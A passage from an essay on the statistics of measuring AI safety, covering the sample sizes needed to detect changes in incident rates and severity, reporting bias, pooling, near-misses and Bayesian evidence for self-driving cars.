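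**tail events per period = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / [ln(ζ₂/ζ₁)]²**

Telling a tail exponent of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes about 140 tail events in each period. The difference between these exponents is large in practice. With an exponent of 0.5, 10% of tail events are at least 100 times the threshold, compared with 4% at 0.7.

If 5% of incidents are tail events, getting 140 tail events in each period takes about 2,800 incidents per period, or 5,600 across both. That is about three times as many as the AI Incident Database has recorded, and every tail event would need a measured size. Smaller changes take more data. Distinguishing a tail index of 0.9 from one of 1.1, which fall on either side of the threshold for a finite mean, takes about 390 tail events per period.

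Even these figures are too low because they apply only when the threshold is known. Drees and colleagues found that choosing it from the data by the usual method can raise the variance of the estimated exponent by 88%, which would increase the 140 to about 260.

Unsettled cases can also make a recent period look milder than it was. Albrecher and Beirlant point out that insurers can take years, sometimes decades, to settle a claim, and that the amount paid so far is only a lower limit on the final cost. A recent period has more of these unsettled claims than an older one.

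Counting the incidents that exceed a fixed level of harm is a less demanding test of severity than estimating an exponent. Detecting a fall in their share from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900 incidents per period, and a consistent rating from 1 to 5 would be enough to sort them. But this test treats a loss just above the level the same as one a thousand times larger, so it can miss a change among the disasters that account for most of the harm.

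### How slowly the average settles

It is even harder to show directly that average harm has fallen. In a sample of n incidents from a power law, the largest is typically about as large as an event with a one in n chance, so its size grows as n^(1/ζ). When ζ is between 1 and 2, the few largest incidents dominate the error in the total, which also grows as n^(1/ζ). Dividing by n gives the error in the average:

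**typical error of the average ∝ n^(1/ζ − 1)**

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(ζ/(ζ − 1)) times as much data. This is 8 times as much when ζ is 1.5 and about 2,000 times when ζ is 1.1.

According to Taleb, an average from a heavy-tailed distribution with the "80/20" pattern needs at least 100 billion (10¹¹) observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. The table compares his figures with those from the formula above.

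| Tail exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Equivalent to 30 normal observations, by the formula | Taleb's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 4 times | 30 | 30 |
| 1.75 | 5 times | 53 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 164 | 567 |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 4,900 | 574,634 |
| 1.14 ("80/20") | 280 times | 1 million | At least 100 billion |
| 1.1 | 2,000 times | 130 million | |

The two columns differ because the formula column assumes that a single observation is, on average, equally far from the mean in both distributions, while Taleb gives the distributions the same scale parameter. With equal scale parameters, a single observation from the 80/20 distribution deviates about four times as much, on average, as one from the normal distribution. Offsetting that extra spread takes a vast amount of data because averages from the 80/20 distribution settle so slowly.

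Taleb's earlier paper *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) gives a different figure, more than a billion. That figure comes from an approximation that raises 30 to a higher power than the paper's definition of convergence implies. A million is probably somewhat too low for a one-sided power law, which converges more slowly at first. Taleb's main point still holds after these corrections, because nobody has a million comparable AI losses.

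Taleb's method calculates the mean from the tail exponent, ζ. Four times as much data halves the standard error, whatever the exponent. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the mean takes about 400 tail events when ζ is 1.5 and about 10,000 when ζ is 1.1, assuming the power law continues beyond the largest recorded event.

### Starting the clock after a disaster

People often measure progress from the last disaster, since that is when reforms begin. This can make safety seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a technology causes an average of ten incidents a year, and that average never changes. The worst of ten years will typically have about 15 incidents, so the year after it will, on average, have about a third fewer.

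The effect on severity is larger. In the earlier example of ten losses, the mean was $19.7 million with the largest loss and $5.2 million without it. If the first period ended with that loss and later losses resembled the other nine, average severity would appear to fall by 74%.

An analyst can apply the rule of three to the time since a disaster if the gaps between incidents are memoryless, as in Richardson's model of war, and if nobody picked that disaster because a long quiet period followed it. But a before-and-after comparison is biased if the disaster itself counts towards the "before" period. Suppose the ten years up to and including a disaster had six incidents and the next ten had none. The disaster is in the first period only because the period was chosen to end with it, so only the other five incidents are evidence, and the drop to zero is no longer statistically significant.

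It is better to take the start date from something other than the incident record, such as the day a new rule took effect. If the analyst searches the record for the date instead, the stricter threshold for a search applies. With seven possible dates, detecting a halved rate then requires about 109 incidents instead of 68.

### When the reporting probability drifts

More data reduce random error, but they do nothing about a change in the reporting probability. Suppose the true incident rate stays the same while the reporting probability falls from 50% to 40%. The recorded rate falls by 20%, and the chance of wrongly announcing an improvement grows with the size of the database:

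| Recorded incidents, both periods | Chance of a significant false improvement |
|---|---|
| 68 | 15% |
| 630 | 80% |
| 2,500 | More than 99.9% |

More observations make the estimate more precise, but it still converges on the wrong number. Errors in measuring exposure have the same effect, so an analyst who overestimates the growth in use by a quarter will also find a false 20% fall.

Medicine has long had this problem with drug side effects, which doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, under regulatory guidance, companies should not use voluntary reports to judge how common a side effect is. If a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale, they should apply the rule of three to the number of patients in their studies.

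Researchers could estimate the reporting probability by taking a list of incidents from an independent source, such as court or hospital records, and checking how many appear in the database. Detecting a drop in that probability from 50% to 40% would take about 390 such incidents in each period. If researchers can only rule out changes in the reporting probability of a fifth or more, they should not interpret a smaller change in recorded incidents as a change in safety.

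### Systems that change too soon

Developers may replace a system before it has produced enough incidents to judge it. Suppose each new version of an AI agent has an incident rate 10% lower than the previous version's. Confirming the improvement between two consecutive versions takes about 2,800 incidents. But after seven updates the rate has fallen by just over half, and confirming the improvement between the first and eighth versions takes fewer than 70 incidents.

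A developer can show that a product line has improved over several years without being able to show that the latest update helped. The long-run trend helps a regulator judge the developer's general approach, but it doesn't rule out a serious new fault in the latest version.

### Pooling

Pooling incidents from several systems or companies reaches the required number sooner. If ten companies each record seven incidents, they have 70 in total, which is just enough to detect a halving of the incident rate.

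This assumes that the mix of systems stays the same. In an invented example, product A causes ten incidents per million uses and product B causes one. In the first year, A accounts for 80% of use, so the combined rate is 8.2. In the second year, both products become 20% more dangerous, but A's share of use drops to 20%. The combined rate falls by nearly 60%, to 3.4. Users as a whole suffer fewer incidents per use, but neither product is safer. Comparing each product with its own past and then averaging the changes avoids mistaking a shift in use for safer products, provided companies report use separately for each product.

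Albrecher and Beirlant describe how insurers routinely combine data on their own rare large claims with data on related risks and expert opinion, and sometimes price a risk without any past claims. Pooling can produce a reasonable premium, but the pooled data are weak evidence of a trend because the borrowed data come from other risks.

### Near-misses

Near-misses are more common than harms, so they can reveal a change earlier. The safety researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed in 1931 that there are 300 near-misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. At that ratio, a workplace would reach 68 near-misses 300 times sooner than 68 major injuries. But *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, notes that people call this ratio a law when it was only an estimate.

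Near-misses can be used to measure a change in harm only if the ratio of harms to near-misses stays constant. Checking this is no easier than measuring the harm itself, because detecting that harms per near-miss had halved would take about 68 harms, even with unlimited near-misses. Evidence for a constant ratio therefore has to come mostly from understanding how the accidents happen. A constant ratio is plausible for minor and serious crashes at the same intersection, but much less plausible for a chatbot's everyday mistakes and large cyberattacks.

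People may also change what they record. When an organisation encourages its staff to report near-misses, the count can rise as safety improves. Counts of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car, have a similar problem. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. Disengagements might fall because the car has improved, or because drivers have come to trust it too much to intervene.

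A single near-miss can still reveal a dangerous weakness, and engineers can fix it without knowing how often it occurs.

### Prior information

An assessor may have good reasons to trust a self-driving car before testing it, such as a separate, simple mechanism that stops the car in an emergency. Bayesian methods combine such reasons with the test results. They normally require the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and when there are few or no failures, arbitrary choices among these probabilities can determine the result. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the assessor states only one limited belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with it.

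In their example, which uses Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, the goal is 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

A single death reverses this advantage. With the 90% belief, it raises the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles, whereas without any prior belief it raises the requirement only from 275 million to about 435 million. This is because, in the least favourable case consistent with the 90% belief, the car is either so safe that a death would be almost impossible or it is dangerous, so a death is strong evidence that it is dangerous.

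The same method can use evidence from an old version of the software to assess an update. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor's 90% belief applied only to the old version. Beyond a certain point, more safe miles in the old version increase the number the new one needs, because they suggest that the old version's death rate was very low, which widens the range of rates at which the new one would be worse.

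Failure-free tests can count for much less when an unchanged car moves to new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car tested in winter and then used in summer. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous for the car, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter testing adds less and less, because it can't show whether summer is more dangerous.

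Developers can also limit the risk while they collect the evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues in which a company deploys cars in stages and uses their safe operation so far to support predictions about the next period.

These reductions in the number of observations needed all depend on the stated confidence being justified. For a simple emergency brake, engineers can examine the design and the record of similar devices. It would be much harder to justify 99% confidence that a retrained language model is no worse than its predecessor.

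### Which claims current AI data can support

The table assumes independent incidents and a constant reporting probability. Clustering would raise most of the numbers.

| Claim | Data needed | Do current AI data meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The incident rate halved | 68 incidents and known exposure | Yes for Waymo's airbag crashes, if its counting rules stayed the same; not for chatbots or AI in general, where exposure and reporting are too uncertain |
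| The incident rate fell by 20% | 630 incidents and known exposure | No; news databases have enough incidents but lack exposure and stable reporting |
| The rate is below a given limit, with no incidents so far | 3 divided by the limit, in uses | Only where companies count use and would detect every incident |
| Self-driving cars have 80% fewer fatal crashes than humans | About 330 million miles | Not quite; Waymo had 271 million by June 2026 |
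| Self-driving cars have 20% fewer deaths than humans | 11 billion miles | No |
| The share of severe incidents fell from 5% to 2.5% | 900 consistently rated incidents per period | Barely in number, but changes in reporting could explain the result |
| The tail exponent rose from 0.5 to 0.7 | 140 tail events per period, with measured sizes | No |
| Average harm is known to within about 10%, if the tail exponent is 1.5 | 400 tail events, and a power law that continues beyond them | No |
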